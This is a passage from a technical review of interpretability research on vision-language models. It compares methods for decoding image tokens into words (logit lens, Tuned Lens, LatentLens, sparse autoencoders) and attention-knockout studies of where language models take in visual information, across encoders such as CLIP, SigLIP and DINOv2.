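However, the interaction could be partly an effect of the scale. The share for LLaMA 3 is near zero with both DINOv2 and SigLIP and can't fall much further, so a real advantage of DINOv2 might not show up there. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP removes the late rise in LLaMA 3 and Qwen2 but not in OLMo, and this difference doesn't depend on the scale.

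With 100 patches, the rise from 25 to 60 per cent is more than five times its standard error, so sampling error can't explain it. The gap between 7.1 and 10.8 per cent may be chance. Each combination also had only one training run in this comparison. Krojer and colleagues retrained OLMo with CLIP using a new random seed, and decodability changed by 0.4 points, but they measured this with LatentLens and in a model whose image tokens are easy to decode. Nobody has shown that a second connector for Qwen2 with SigLIP would also lack the late rise.

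The paper doesn't explain why these three models fail. Vector length may be one reason. Image token vectors are much longer in LLaMA 3 and Qwen2 than in OLMo, so each layer's addition would change their direction less. But length can't be the whole explanation, since LLaMA 3 and Qwen2 do show the rise with CLIP.

### Input embeddings and the Tuned Lens

Comparing the same states with the input embedding matrix gives a different ranking. In OLMo models, 34 to 62 per cent of image tokens were decodable this way, starting at the input. The share was 20 to 50 per cent in LLaMA 3 models and below 20 per cent at every layer in Qwen2 models. These ranges cover all three encoders, so the language model makes a large difference here too.

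For LLaMA 3 with SigLIP or DINOv2, this method finds fitting words for at least 20 per cent of the tokens, whereas the logit lens averages about 7 per cent. The image tokens in those models therefore contain something word-like that the logit lens misses. In Qwen2 with CLIP or DINOv2, by contrast, few tokens resemble input embeddings, but the logit lens decodes many at late layers. So "image tokens can be decoded into words" can mean at least two things, either of which can be true of a model without the other. The connector's outputs may resemble word embeddings, or the language model's later layers may bring image tokens close to its output vocabulary.

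Krojer and colleagues report an average interpretability of 7.2 per cent for LLaMA 3 with DINOv2 under the logit lens, which contradicts their statement that DINOv2 tokens are highly interpretable with every method they tried.

Krojer and colleagues also tested six finished models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. Both methods typically decoded an average of 11 to 35 per cent of image tokens, but the input embeddings decoded 70 per cent in Molmo-72B. The Allen Institute for AI built Molmo-72B on Qwen2-72B, although Krojer and colleagues attribute the result to an OLMo language model. The Qwen2 base makes the result more surprising, because the frozen Qwen2-7B models stayed below 20 per cent. Molmo's developers also trained the language model on images, so that training or the model's larger size could explain the difference.

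The logit lens might fail at early layers merely because states there use different coordinates from those at the end. The Tuned Lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to correct for this. For each layer it learns a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ that adjust the state before the output matrix reads it:

$$\hat h = h + A h + b$$

Training makes the resulting word probabilities as close as possible to those the model produces at the last layer for the same position. Krojer and colleagues trained such adjustments on about 1.15 million image tokens for four of their models. The table gives average decodability in per cent:

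| Model | Logit lens | Tuned Lens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 + SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| LLaMA 3 + DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2 + SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 |
| OLMo + CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 |

The adjustment raised decodability by 1.8 points in one model and lowered it in the other three. In OLMo with CLIP, it improved decodability in the early layers but reduced it by 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31. A coordinate mismatch therefore isn't the main reason for the low scores, unless it is one that this correction can't remove.

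The Tuned Lens is probably trained on the wrong target. It learns to reproduce the last layer's output at each image position, but caption training sets no target for the output at those positions. If the last layer's top prediction at an image position is a comma, a perfect Tuned Lens would return a comma there from every layer.

### Caption quality as a rival explanation

A model that extracts less from an image should have fewer image tokens with fitting words, so weak captions might explain low decodability. The DINOv2 models do write much worse captions. GPT-4o graded captions for 300 images on a scale from 1 to 10:

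| Frozen language model | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 6.60 | 6.75 | 4.30 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 6.79 | 6.95 | 4.46 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7.08 | 6.77 | 4.54 |

The caption grades don't match the logit-lens results. LLaMA 3 with SigLIP has the second-best captions of the nine but the lowest decodability. OLMo with DINOv2 has the worst captions, but its image tokens reach 60 to 80 per cent decodability at late layers. Krojer and colleagues likewise conclude that caption quality and interpretability don't go together.

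Caption quality can still affect what a decodable token contains. On images of written text, the DINOv2 models returned generic words such as "screenshot" where a CLIP model gave the written words. The judge accepts "screenshot" because it is true of the image. Two encoders can therefore have the same decodability even though one supplies much less information. A stricter test would grade how specific the words are, or measure whether someone could tell two similar patches apart using only the words.

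### Content of the patch or prediction of the next word

A language model learns to predict the next token at each position, so a late-layer logit lens applied to the word "couch" in a sentence may well return "potato". The same could happen on an image token, and the results would then reflect the model's next-token prediction instead of what the patch shows.

Krojer and colleagues found this on images of written text, using OLMo with CLIP. On an image token covering the word "couch", the logit lens returned "potato". On other tokens it returned the word that actually came next in the image. The problem is easiest to notice with written text because the current word and the next word differ. In a photograph of a dog on grass, the patch to the right of a dog patch usually also shows the dog, so "dog" could be either a description of the current patch or a prediction of the next one. The judge's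 box also covers the neighbouring patches, so its verdicts don't distinguish the description from the prediction.

Prediction can also lower the score. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) applied the logit lens to image tokens at layers 26 to 28 and got mostly commas, articles and prepositions, which are likely continuations of almost any text. After removing a component that text states share, it got "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck" from the same tokens. These are selected examples, but they show that an image token can encode a fitting word even when other words score higher. Something similar may be happening in LLaMA 3 with SigLIP and DINOv2. One could test this by removing the same component from all nine models and checking whether the late rise then appears in each.

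The Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, takes a different route. Instead of treating an intermediate state as if it were a final one, it estimates how a small change in that state would alter later final states. In the notation of *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), slightly simplified, the average effect is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

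where the average runs over many inputs and over pairs of positions $t$ and $t'$. The lens multiplies the state by $J_\ell$ and then applies the output matrix as usual. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) adapts it to vision-language models by counting only effects on text positions. This suits image tokens, because text positions are where training does set a target.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) used both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on image tokens, one patch at a time. The test only required choosing between two candidates, such as "dog" and "grass", which is easier than finding a word in the whole vocabulary. It used one encoder, so it doesn't show whether the Jacobian lens would also succeed in the combinations where the logit lens fails.

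### Whether visual content leaves its patch

Reading image tokens patch by patch assumes that each token still describes its own part of the picture. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, argue that this correspondence breaks down inside the language model because attention mixes image tokens with text tokens, and information about a patch drifts away from its position. They say this is why logit-lens maps, which colour each patch by the score of a word such as "cat", often work badly in models newer than LLaVA, such as Qwen2.5-VL.

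The proposed cause doesn't fit the described architecture, which places the image before the text. Causal attention therefore keeps the text from influencing the image tokens, as *Encoded but Unused* also notes. An image token also doesn't lose information when a text token attends to it, because attention adds to the text token's state and leaves the image token's state unchanged.

Content can still spread from one image token to another, both in the encoder and in the language model. Neo and colleagues tested how far object information has spread at the language model's input. They replaced chosen image tokens with an average image token and checked whether LLaVA-1.5 still mentioned the object in its description:

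| Tokens replaced (average number) | Descriptions that lost the object |
|---|---|
| On the object (12.6) | 33.3% |
| On the object and one patch around it (33.4) | 71.8% |
| Most influential by a gradient method (40) | 48.7% |
| Random (40) | 2.4% |

Most of the information about an object thus lies on the object or within one patch of its edge. Neo and colleagues describe a set of 4,318 images, but their results for LLaVA-1.5's descriptions probably come from about 40, because the percentages are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, gave a similar contrast, with 82.9 per cent for the object and its surroundings and 8.5 per cent for random tokens.

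The experiment shows where information enters the language model, but that information could still spread to other tokens in later layers. Neo and colleagues found a possible example in a photograph of apples, where the logit lens returned numbers at background tokens, perhaps the number of apples. When they replaced those tokens with an average token, the numbers still appeared and the description didn't change. The replaced tokens no longer carried anything from this photograph, so the language model must have produced the numbers there, either from other image tokens or from patterns learned in training. A word decoded at a patch may therefore not come from that patch, and the model may not use it.

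Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's measurements also conflict with their claim about newer models. They turned the maps into outlines of a described object and measured how much these overlapped the true outline. On RefCOCO, Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.2 per cent before any further training and LLaVA-1.5 scored 59.4. Qwen2.5-VL led by a similar margin on both related benchmarks. The poor maps they show for Qwen2.5-VL are individual examples.

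Their remedy is an extra training loss that applies the logit lens to the image tokens directly. For an object named $v$ whose box contains the image tokens $P'$ out of all image tokens $P$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLL}} = -\frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{s \in P'} \log p(v \mid h_s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|P \setminus P'|}\sum_{s \in P \setminus P'} \log\big(1 - p(v \mid h_s)\big)$$

The first term of the loss raises the probability of the object's name inside the box, and the second lowers it elsewhere. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, the loss raised the overlap on RefCOCO from 61.2 to 67.8 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 65.1 to 71.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy rose by 2.4 and 3.4 points on POPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is present, but by only 0.1 and 0.3 points on the general questions of VQAv2.

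So the same encoder and language model can become much easier to read with the logit lens without much change in how well they answer general questions. Lower logit-lens decodability after an encoder swap therefore doesn't show that the language model has lost information about the image. For example, LLaMA 3 with SigLIP has the lowest decodability but some of the best captions.

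## Comparing image tokens with words in context

The logit lens compares an image token only with the model's output vocabulary, so it can miss content that the language model represents in another form. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022), an early study that swapped vision encoders, gave reason to expect such content. It showed that a frozen language model can describe images when only a linear map connects it to the vision encoder.

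### A linear map from three encoders

Merullo and colleagues connected three encoders to GPT-J, a frozen language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained a single matrix per encoder on image captions. BEIT had learned to predict hidden parts of images, without labels or text. NF-ResNet50, a convolutional network, had learned to sort photographs into ImageNet classes, which counts as weak language supervision because the classes correspond to words. CLIP had learned from full captions. A fourth model used BEIT after further training on classification.

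| Encoder | Language supervision | Captions, COCO | Captions, NoCaps | Questions, VQA (%) | Animals named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEIT | none | 22.3 | 18.9 | 24.9 | 13 |
| NF-ResNet50 | class labels | 36.2 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 43 |
| BEIT + classification | class labels | 51.0 | 45.3 | – | – |
| CLIP | captions | 54.9 | 43.9 | 33.3 | 59 |

The caption scores measure how many informative words a caption shares with human-written captions. Encoders with random weights scored about 5, so even BEIT's vectors gave the language model a good deal of usable information. But BEIT did no better at answering questions than a random network, which scored 25.3. When the prompt included four worked examples, BEIT scored 31.7, below the 37.0 that GPT-J reached with no image.

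The three encoders differ in architecture, training data and number of image tokens (196 for BEIT, 2 for NF-ResNet50 and 144 for CLIP). The most informative comparison is therefore between the two versions of BEIT, which have the same architecture, set of images and token count. Training on class labels more than doubled BEIT's caption scores and raised them above CLIP's on NoCaps.

When a caption named the wrong animal, that animal was about equally close to the right one in a taxonomy of words for all three encoders. Merullo and colleagues conclude that the encoders pass on visual properties equally well and differ mainly in how well they pass on categories. But the comparison covers only errors, which occurred on 41 per cent of the pictures with CLIP and 87 per cent with BEIT. CLIP's errors presumably come from harder pictures, so "equally well" is too strong. Linear classifiers trained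 directly on the encoders' outputs also recovered less fine detail from BEIT, so the information needed to name the animals correctly was probably missing before the linear map.

### How LatentLens works

Merullo and colleagues mostly judged the text that came out of the language model. Krojer and colleagues developed LatentLens to examine the image tokens themselves. A word's state in the middle of a sentence differs from its entry in the input or output matrix, because attention has added information from the preceding words. LatentLens compares image tokens with such states:

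1. Run about 3 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with captioned regions, through the same language model as plain text.
2. Store the states of their tokens at eight layers, keeping at most 20 states per vocabulary item at each layer.
3. Record the state of an image token at any layer and compute its cosine similarity to every stored state, including those from other layers.
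4. Return the five closest, each as a word together with its description.

If $r_{d,t}^{(m)}$ is the state of token $t$ in description $d$ after layer $m$, the closest match to an image token $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is

$$(d^*, t^*, m^*) = \arg\max_{d,\,t,\,m}\ \frac{h_i^{(\ell)} \cdot r_{d,t}^{(m)}}{\lVert h_i^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert r_{d,t}^{(m)}\rVert}$$

In one example, an image token from a tower matches the state of "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". That state also carries information from the preceding words, "stone tower with gold". The output matrix, by contrast, has only one row for "clocks", whatever words precede it. In 50 accepted matches that Krojer and colleagues checked by hand, the preceding words improved the description in 64 per cent and were misleading in 8 per cent.

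The GPT-5 judge receives only the five matched words, because full descriptions distracted it. This keeps the comparison with the logit lens fairly even, but LatentLens has an advantage because its words come from descriptions of pictures, while the output vocabulary also contains punctuation, fragments of code and many languages. Averaged over three models that together used all three encoders, LatentLens found fitting words for 72 per cent of image tokens with all the stored states and 58 per cent with only 0.1 per cent of them. A rather small stock of picture words is therefore often enough for the judge to find one that fits. The judge does reject poor matches, since the share was only 12 per cent when the connector for OLMo with CLIP had trained for just 100 steps.

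### Decodability with CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2

In almost all of the nine frozen models, LatentLens found fitting words for 60 to 85 per cent of image tokens at every layer measured. The exceptions were some OLMo models, which dropped to about 53 per cent at the last layer. Krojer and colleagues give averages over layers for four models:

| Model | Logit lens (%) | LatentLens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 + SigLIP | 7.1 | 62.3 |
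| LLaMA 3 + DINOv2 | 7.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2 + SigLIP | 10.8 | 74.3 |
| OLMo + CLIP | 34.3 | 72.3 |

Measured with LatentLens, LLaMA 3 with DINOv2 has the highest decodability of the four. Someone who replaced CLIP with DINOv2 in that model and used only the logit lens would have concluded that image tokens can't be decoded without CLIP. The logit-lens result supports only the claim that, with some encoders, the later layers don't bring image tokens close to the output vocabulary. The models do differ in this way, but the tokens still resemble words in context.

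Of the words that the judge accepted, about 16 per cent described something elsewhere in the image, and 19 per cent were only loosely related to the patch. With 100 patches per model, the 15-point gap between SigLIP and DINOv2 in LLaMA 3 is a little over twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence that DINOv2's tokens are easier to decode.

The results vary much more among finished models, whose developers trained the language model on images too. Decodability averaged 86 per cent in Molmo-7B-D and 55 to 62 per cent in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, but only 33 to 35 per cent in LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The last two results don't fit the paper's claim that most image tokens are interpretable in every model studied. These models differ in too many ways to tell whether the encoder affects decodability.

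### A resemblance to the middle layers

LatentLens searches all the stored layers, so it also shows which stage of text processing an image token resembles. Krojer and colleagues found that a token that has just left the connector usually resembles text from the middle layers, around layers 8 to 16, rather than text from the first layers, which one might expect. They call this the "Mid-Layer Leap".

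The details vary with the combination of encoder and language model. In OLMo with SigLIP, most matches for input image tokens come from layer 8, and from that layer onward image tokens match text from their own layer. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, the best matches come from layer 16, whichever layer the image token is taken from. The matching layer also stays roughly constant in the LLaMA 3 models. These layer numbers are approximate because LatentLens stores text states only at layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 and near the end.

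A plausible explanation is that image tokens enter the language model with more context than words do. A word enters as a fixed vector and acquires its meaning in the sentence over several layers. The vision encoder has already added information from the rest of the picture to each image token, so the token may enter in a state that text reaches only in later layers.

Cosine similarity could also produce part of the pattern. A language model's states share a large component across all words. If that component at layer 16 of Qwen2 pointed the same way as a component shared by all image tokens, layer 16 would give the highest similarity in every comparison, regardless of content. Krojer and colleagues looked for a few dominant dimensions that could distort the similarities and found no systematic evidence of them, but their check could miss a common direction spread over many dimensions. Subtracting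 each layer's average state before the comparison would test for this.

The frozen language models change the direction of image tokens very little. Krojer and colleagues compared each token's state in later layers with its state at the input. For text, the cosine similarity often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while for image tokens it often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers. They take this as a sign that image tokens arrive already processed. A simpler explanation is that the vectors for image tokens are often far longer than those for text tokens, so the same additions would barely turn them. For example, if a layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to a state of length 10, the state turns by 45 degrees and its cosine with the old state is 0.71. If the state has length 1,000, it turns by about half a degree and the cosine stays above 0.999.

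For this reason, high decodability "at all layers" is mostly evidence about what the encoder and connector supply, and less about what the language model does afterwards. If a token hardly changes between the input and layer 8, measuring it at layer 8 nearly repeats the measurement at the input.

Qwen2-VL behaves differently from the frozen models. The cosine similarity between its image tokens and their input states falls from 0.96 to 0.10 as the tokens pass through the layers. At the input, the tokens match text representations from layer 4, and from layer 1 onward they match those from their own layer. Its developers trained both the encoder and the language model on images, which probably explains much of the change, although Qwen2-VL also differs from the frozen models in its data and image processing.

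### Ablations on OLMo with CLIP

To find out what the results depend on, Krojer and colleagues retrained one of the nine models, OLMo with CLIP, in several ways. They measured the change in decodability from the original 72.3 per cent, and how many of a token's five nearest words stayed the same:

| Change | Decodability (points) | Shared words out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed | +0.4 | 2.5 |
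| Linear connector instead of three layers | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | −2.5 | 1.8 |
| Language model trained too | +5.5 | 1.9 |
| Spatial task, language model frozen | −34.2 | 0.0 |
| Spatial task, language model trained too | −30.2 | 0.0 |

The new seed is the baseline for the other rows, and the new words usually had similar meanings to the ones they replaced. With the linear connector, 2.9 of the 5 words changed, only slightly more than with a new seed. A linear map is therefore enough to give CLIP's vectors a word-like form, which agrees with what Merullo and colleagues found in captions. Training the language model raised decodability by 5.5 points, but with 100 patches this could be chance.

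Only the spatial task, whose answers were "top" or "bottom", made a large difference. The words that still passed were a few generic ones such as "upper", "background" and "outside". So the resemblance to words depends on training the connector to support descriptions, and attaching CLIP to a language model isn't enough to produce it. In checkpoints from a rerun with captions, the resemblance appeared first at the input. After 1,000 of the 12,000 steps, decodability was 67 per cent in the first two layers measured but only 17 per cent in the deeper ones.

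Krojer and colleagues did not repeat these ablations with SigLIP or DINOv2, so it is not known whether DINOv2's image tokens would stay as decodable with a linear connector. They might depend more on the three-layer connector, because DINOv2 never learned to match images with text. Repeating the spatial task with DINOv2 would also help test whether caption training makes image tokens resemble words. If it does, decodability should drop sharply, as it did with CLIP.

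The ablations also don't test whether CLIP and DINOv2 lead to the same words at the same place in the same picture, which would be the most direct comparison between the encoders. Even identical encoders would share only about 2.5 of 5 words, so an overlap of 2 words between CLIP and DINOv2 would be high.

### Early or late alignment

Other researchers have used different methods to find the layer at which image tokens come to resemble text, and have reached different answers. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, joined CLIP to a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model through a linear connector. They used sparse autoencoders trained on text, one dictionary for each layer, and measured three things at the image positions:

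- how accurately the dictionary reconstructs an image token
- how many dictionary entries it needs
- how often one of the three strongest entries has a description that matches the image

All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the encoder's output fits the middle and later layers of the language model better than the early ones. Kravets and colleagues later found the same late alignment in Gemma 2 with other encoders too.

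Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, dispute that the alignment appears only in later layers. They start from a word and search for an image that matches it. For "Jupiter", they record the word's state at some layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtract the average state of 100 other words. They then adjust the pixels of a plain grey image over 600 steps until a weighted average of its patch states, minus the same average for the original grey image, points in the same direction. Finally, they ask GPT-5, which plays no part in the search, what the picture shows.

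At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than 50 per cent of the animals, about 50 per cent of the activities and 70 per cent of the seasons. It was told the category each time, so a blind guess at the season would be right 25 per cent of the time. Without that hint, it reliably recognised only animals. Pictures for famous people and nationalities failed at every layer. The search may have missed suitable images, so the method gives only a lower bound on alignment.

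Recognition dropped sharply at layers 15 and 20 of Gemma 3, but not in the middle layers of InternVL 3 8B, the only other model tested. Some pictures contained the written word instead of the thing it names. Those matches may depend on the encoder's ability to read text, so the same search might do worse with an encoder such as DINOv2. Neither Wybitul and colleagues nor Venhoff and colleagues varied the encoder.

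| Method | Image tokens compared with | Where they align |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | text features of the same layer | around layer 18 of 26 |
| Synthesised images | a word's direction at the same layer | from layer 1, for some concepts |
| LatentLens | text states of any stored layer | from the input, mostly with middle layers |

These results conflict less than they seem to. A dictionary has to reconstruct the whole image token, while the synthesis method tests only whether a state can point towards the right concept. Wybitul and colleagues also tested real photographs of apples and oranges. In the early and late layers of Gemma 3, the direction for "apple" was closer to apple photographs than to orange ones. But the similarities varied erratically and were sometimes negative, and in the middle layers the directions for both words were closer to random noise than to photographs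 of either fruit. An image token can therefore point somewhat towards the right word even when most of its vector does not resemble text.

The resemblance to middle layers could explain the rest of the disagreement. If image tokens at the input are like text from layer 8 or 16, a dictionary trained on text from layer 1 should describe them poorly, even though they are text-like. Applying a middle-layer dictionary to image tokens from the first layer would test this. If the error fell, the late alignment that Venhoff and colleagues reported would partly reflect their choice to compare each layer only with itself.

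Training the language model on images may also matter. Wybitul and colleagues attribute the early alignment in Gemma 3 to this training. But Krojer and colleagues found decodable image tokens at the input of frozen language models, so this training isn't necessary for every form of early alignment.

### Whether the word belongs to the patch

LatentLens finds similar decodability for CLIP and DINOv2, but a large difference appears when one asks whether the decoded concept is at the right place. Kravets and colleagues tested this on 380 COCO photographs. They took the three dictionary entries that responded most strongly in each photograph at each layer, kept those that named an object in it, and checked whether the token with the strongest response lay inside that object's box. The encoders all received 224-pixel images and supplied 256 patch tokens, so resolution and token count can't explain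 the differences:

| Encoder, with Gemma 2 2B | Strongest token inside the box | Replacement score, ordinary training | Replacement score, extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 20% | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| I-JEPA | 70% | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| DINOv2 | 93% | 0.06 | 1.46 |

Kravets and colleagues attribute CLIP's low figure to its training, which optimizes a single summary of the whole image. Picking a token at random would match CLIP's figure if the boxes covered about a fifth of the image on average. CLIP improved with larger language models, especially Gemma 2 9B, but DINOv2 still scored much higher.

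Most of CLIP's image tokens may still describe their own surroundings, even if a few respond strongly to things anywhere in the image. In LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP, Neo and colleagues found most of an object's information on or right next to the object. Kravets and colleagues looked only at the strongest response to each concept, which may come from one of those few tokens.

This test did not include SigLIP, but *Locality Alignment Improves Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives an indirect reason to expect that it would resemble CLIP. A short extra round of training without labels, using less than 1 per cent of the original computation, considerably improved the local detail in both encoders, so both had evidently lacked some of it. However, that work tested the encoders' own features, not image tokens inside a language model.

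### Resemblance and use

A token that resembles "clocks" isn't necessarily the reason the model mentions a clock. The model might rely on other tokens, or on a part of the same token that has no close match in text. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown whether the words LatentLens returns affect the model's output. They tried zeroing out about 30 per cent of the image tokens, either interpretable or uninterpretable ones, to see which mattered more for captions. Some language models behaved strangely, and the researchers considered the results too preliminary to publish.

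The replacement scores in the table above do come from an intervention, in which Kravets and colleagues tried to turn one object into another by adding a concept direction at its patches. DINOv2 scored highest with the extra loss that pulls image tokens towards the text dictionary, but lowest with ordinary training, at 0.06 out of 2. So a model can use text directions at image positions after training with the extra loss, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinarily trained models do.

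The failure under ordinary training isn't good evidence against such use either. Kravets and colleagues added every direction with the same strength of 10, which would barely change the direction of a very long vector. In Krojer and colleagues' models, DINOv2 produced the longest image token vectors with every language model. The extra loss penalises long vectors that the dictionary can't reconstruct, so it may have made the tokens short enough to steer. Scaling each addition to the token's length would distinguish this explanation from a real difference between encoders.

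For LatentLens, the corresponding test would push a token away from "clocks" and towards another neighbour, such as "windows", and check whether the caption changes. Krojer expects the caption would often change, but has not yet run the experiment.

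## The layers where the language model takes in visual information

An image token that resembles "clocks" can influence a caption only if some text position attends to it, which can happen at any layer of the language model. The absorption layers are the layers where text positions take in the information from image tokens needed for the answer. Which layers these are could depend on the language model, whose attention heads select what to copy, or on the encoder and connector, which determine what information is available to copy.

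Eight studies have looked for these layers, or for related stages, in more than a dozen finished models. None of them swaps only the encoder, so the evidence about encoders comes from comparing models that differ in several ways at once.

### Attention knockout

Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen positions at chosen layers and measures how the output changes. Geva and colleagues used it in 2023 to trace how text-only models recall facts, and other groups have since applied it to images.

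Before a softmax turns an attention head's scores into weights, the ordinary causal mask $M$ adds $-\infty$ wherever a position would attend to a later one. Knockout adds a second mask, which Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, write as

$$M^{\text{ko}}[p,q] = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } q \in P_{\text{src}} \text{ and } p \in P_{\text{tgt}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d} + M + M^{\text{ko}}\right)$$

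Here $p$ is the position that attends and $q$ is the position it attends to. $P_{\text{src}}$ contains the positions whose information is to be blocked, such as those of the image, and $P_{\text{tgt}}$ contains the positions that should not receive it, such as those of the question. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, every blocked weight becomes zero, and the softmax rescales the others so that they still sum to one.

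Suppose that a user asks "What colour is the sofa?", and that at one head the word "sofa" attends to only four positions. With invented scores, blocking the image has this effect:

| Position attended to | Score | Weight, normal run | Weight, image blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image token on the sofa | 2 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Image token on the wall | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| "colour" | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| "sofa" itself | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

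The word "sofa" now collects nothing from the picture at this layer. A complete test goes as follows:

1. Run the image and question normally, and record the model's answer ("red") and its probability $p_1$, say 0.80.
2. Add the mask to every head in the chosen layers, with the image as source and the question as target.
3. Run the model again and record the new probability $p_2$ of the same answer, say 0.56.
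4. Compute the relative change, $100 \times (p_2 - p_1)/p_1$, which here is −30 per cent.
5. Move the mask to other layers and repeat.

Blocking a single layer may change little even if that layer normally matters, because the same information can often reach the question tokens one layer later. Researchers therefore usually block several neighbouring layers together, which makes the location less precise. A large drop does not necessarily mean that the answer needed the blocked information. Such gaps do not occur in training, and rescaling the weights gives everything that isn't blocked more influence, so part of the drop may come from general disruption.

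### From the image to the question, then to the answer

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied knockout to four LLaVA models, all with the same CLIP encoder. They used about 5,500 questions from GQA in six groups, such as whether a door is made of wood or metal, or whether it is to the left or right of a bed. For each model they kept only questions it answered correctly. (Their printed formula swaps the two indices of the mask. Taken literally, it would block the image from attending to the question, which the causal mask already prevents.)

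Their main results come from LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose language model has 40 layers. They blocked nine layers at a time:

| Blocked route | Layers with the largest effect | Relative change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to last position | none clear | close to zero in most groups |
| Question to last position | middle layers | down by as much as 30% |
| Image to question | around 0–4 | about −60% on average |
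| Image to question | around 10 | about −21% in four groups, less in the other two |

The last position, where the model produces its answer, thus takes in little directly from the image. It gets the visual information from the question positions, which collect it first. Separate measurements by Zhang and colleagues, who applied the logit lens at the last position, agree with this order. The answer's probability rose from near zero to between 20 and 70 per cent around the middle layers, just after the question positions had taken in the visual information.

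They also separated the image tokens on objects mentioned in the question from the rest. Blocking the rest caused most of the early drop, while blocking the object tokens caused most of the drop around layer 10. They conclude that general information about the whole image reaches the question tokens first, and details of the relevant objects reach them later.

The evidence for the later stage is stronger, because that stage depends on the tokens one would expect the answer to need. The early stage has other possible explanations. Blocking the tokens outside the objects disturbs the model more, because they usually outnumber those on the objects. The nine-layer window also makes it hard to tell how many early layers are involved. Only windows centred on layers 0 to 4 include layer 0, since one centred on layer 5 starts at layer 1. The early drop would therefore look much the same if only layer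 0 mattered. If so, the drop should end sooner with narrower windows.

Zhang and colleagues report similar findings for the other three models, one of which uses Llama 3 instead of Vicuna. Two of the four models also receive a variable and usually larger number of image tokens. The order of the stages therefore stays the same when the language model or the number of image tokens changes, but we can't tell from this study whether it also does when the encoder changes.

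### Middle layers in a larger model

Kaduri and colleagues studied InternVL2-76B, which combines a 6-billion-parameter encoder called InternViT with a language model of 80 layers. They asked it to describe 80 photographs from COCO, blocked various routes, and had a language model compare the objects in the new description with those in the original. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

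where $TP$ counts objects in both descriptions, $FP$ objects that appear only in the new one, and $FN$ objects that have gone missing. The judge is somewhat inconsistent, so a practically undamaged description scores about 0.8 instead of 1.

| Blocked route | Blocked layers | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Image to generated words | all | 0.4 |
| Image to the request "describe the image" | all | 0 |
| Either route, or both | all except 20–40 | 0.75–0.81 |
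| Either route, or both | 40 and later | about 0.8 |

The model could therefore describe the image almost normally when text positions could attend to it only at layers 20 to 40, a quarter of the network.

With the first route blocked, the model could generate words using only the image information already gathered at the request's positions. It still named the main objects but missed smaller ones, such as a bagel next to a pigeon or the toothpaste beside a sink. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the request's positions hold a summary of the image, and that the model gets finer details directly from the image tokens as it generates each word.

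The zero score in the second row is weaker evidence for such a summary. In the examples, the model apologised and said it couldn't describe images. The request's positions may only need to carry the information that an image is present, and the model may refuse when that information is missing.

A further experiment showed that the summary contains what sort of picture it is, but little about numbers or colours. The researchers kept the states at the request's positions, discarded the image tokens, and asked new yes-or-no questions. Averaged over ten tasks, the model answered 61 per cent correctly, compared with 85 per cent with the full image and 50 per cent for guessing. It scored above 70 per cent on recognising scenes and artworks, but only 47 per cent on counting and on colours. When the researchers also kept the 5 per cent of image tokens that had received the most attention, the average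 rose to 81 per cent.

Both studies find that text positions after the image collect visual information before the model produces its answer. Their results differ on the early layers, which mattered most in LLaVA-1.5-13B but were dispensable in InternVL2-76B. The difference in models may not be the main reason, since Kaduri and colleagues say that their findings also hold for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The studies also use different measures, the probability of the answer and a count of named objects. If an answer's probability falls by 60 per cent, from 0.90 to 0.36, it may still be the model's first choice, and the count would then show no damage.

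### Changing the language model, or the number of image tokens

In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) used linear probes to look for stages. They showed each model photographs of dogs and asked whether the image showed an animal. At every layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict the dog's breed from the state at the last position. They then changed the question and checked whether the same classifiers still worked. If a new wording lowers accuracy at some layer, the state there depends on the wording as well as the picture.

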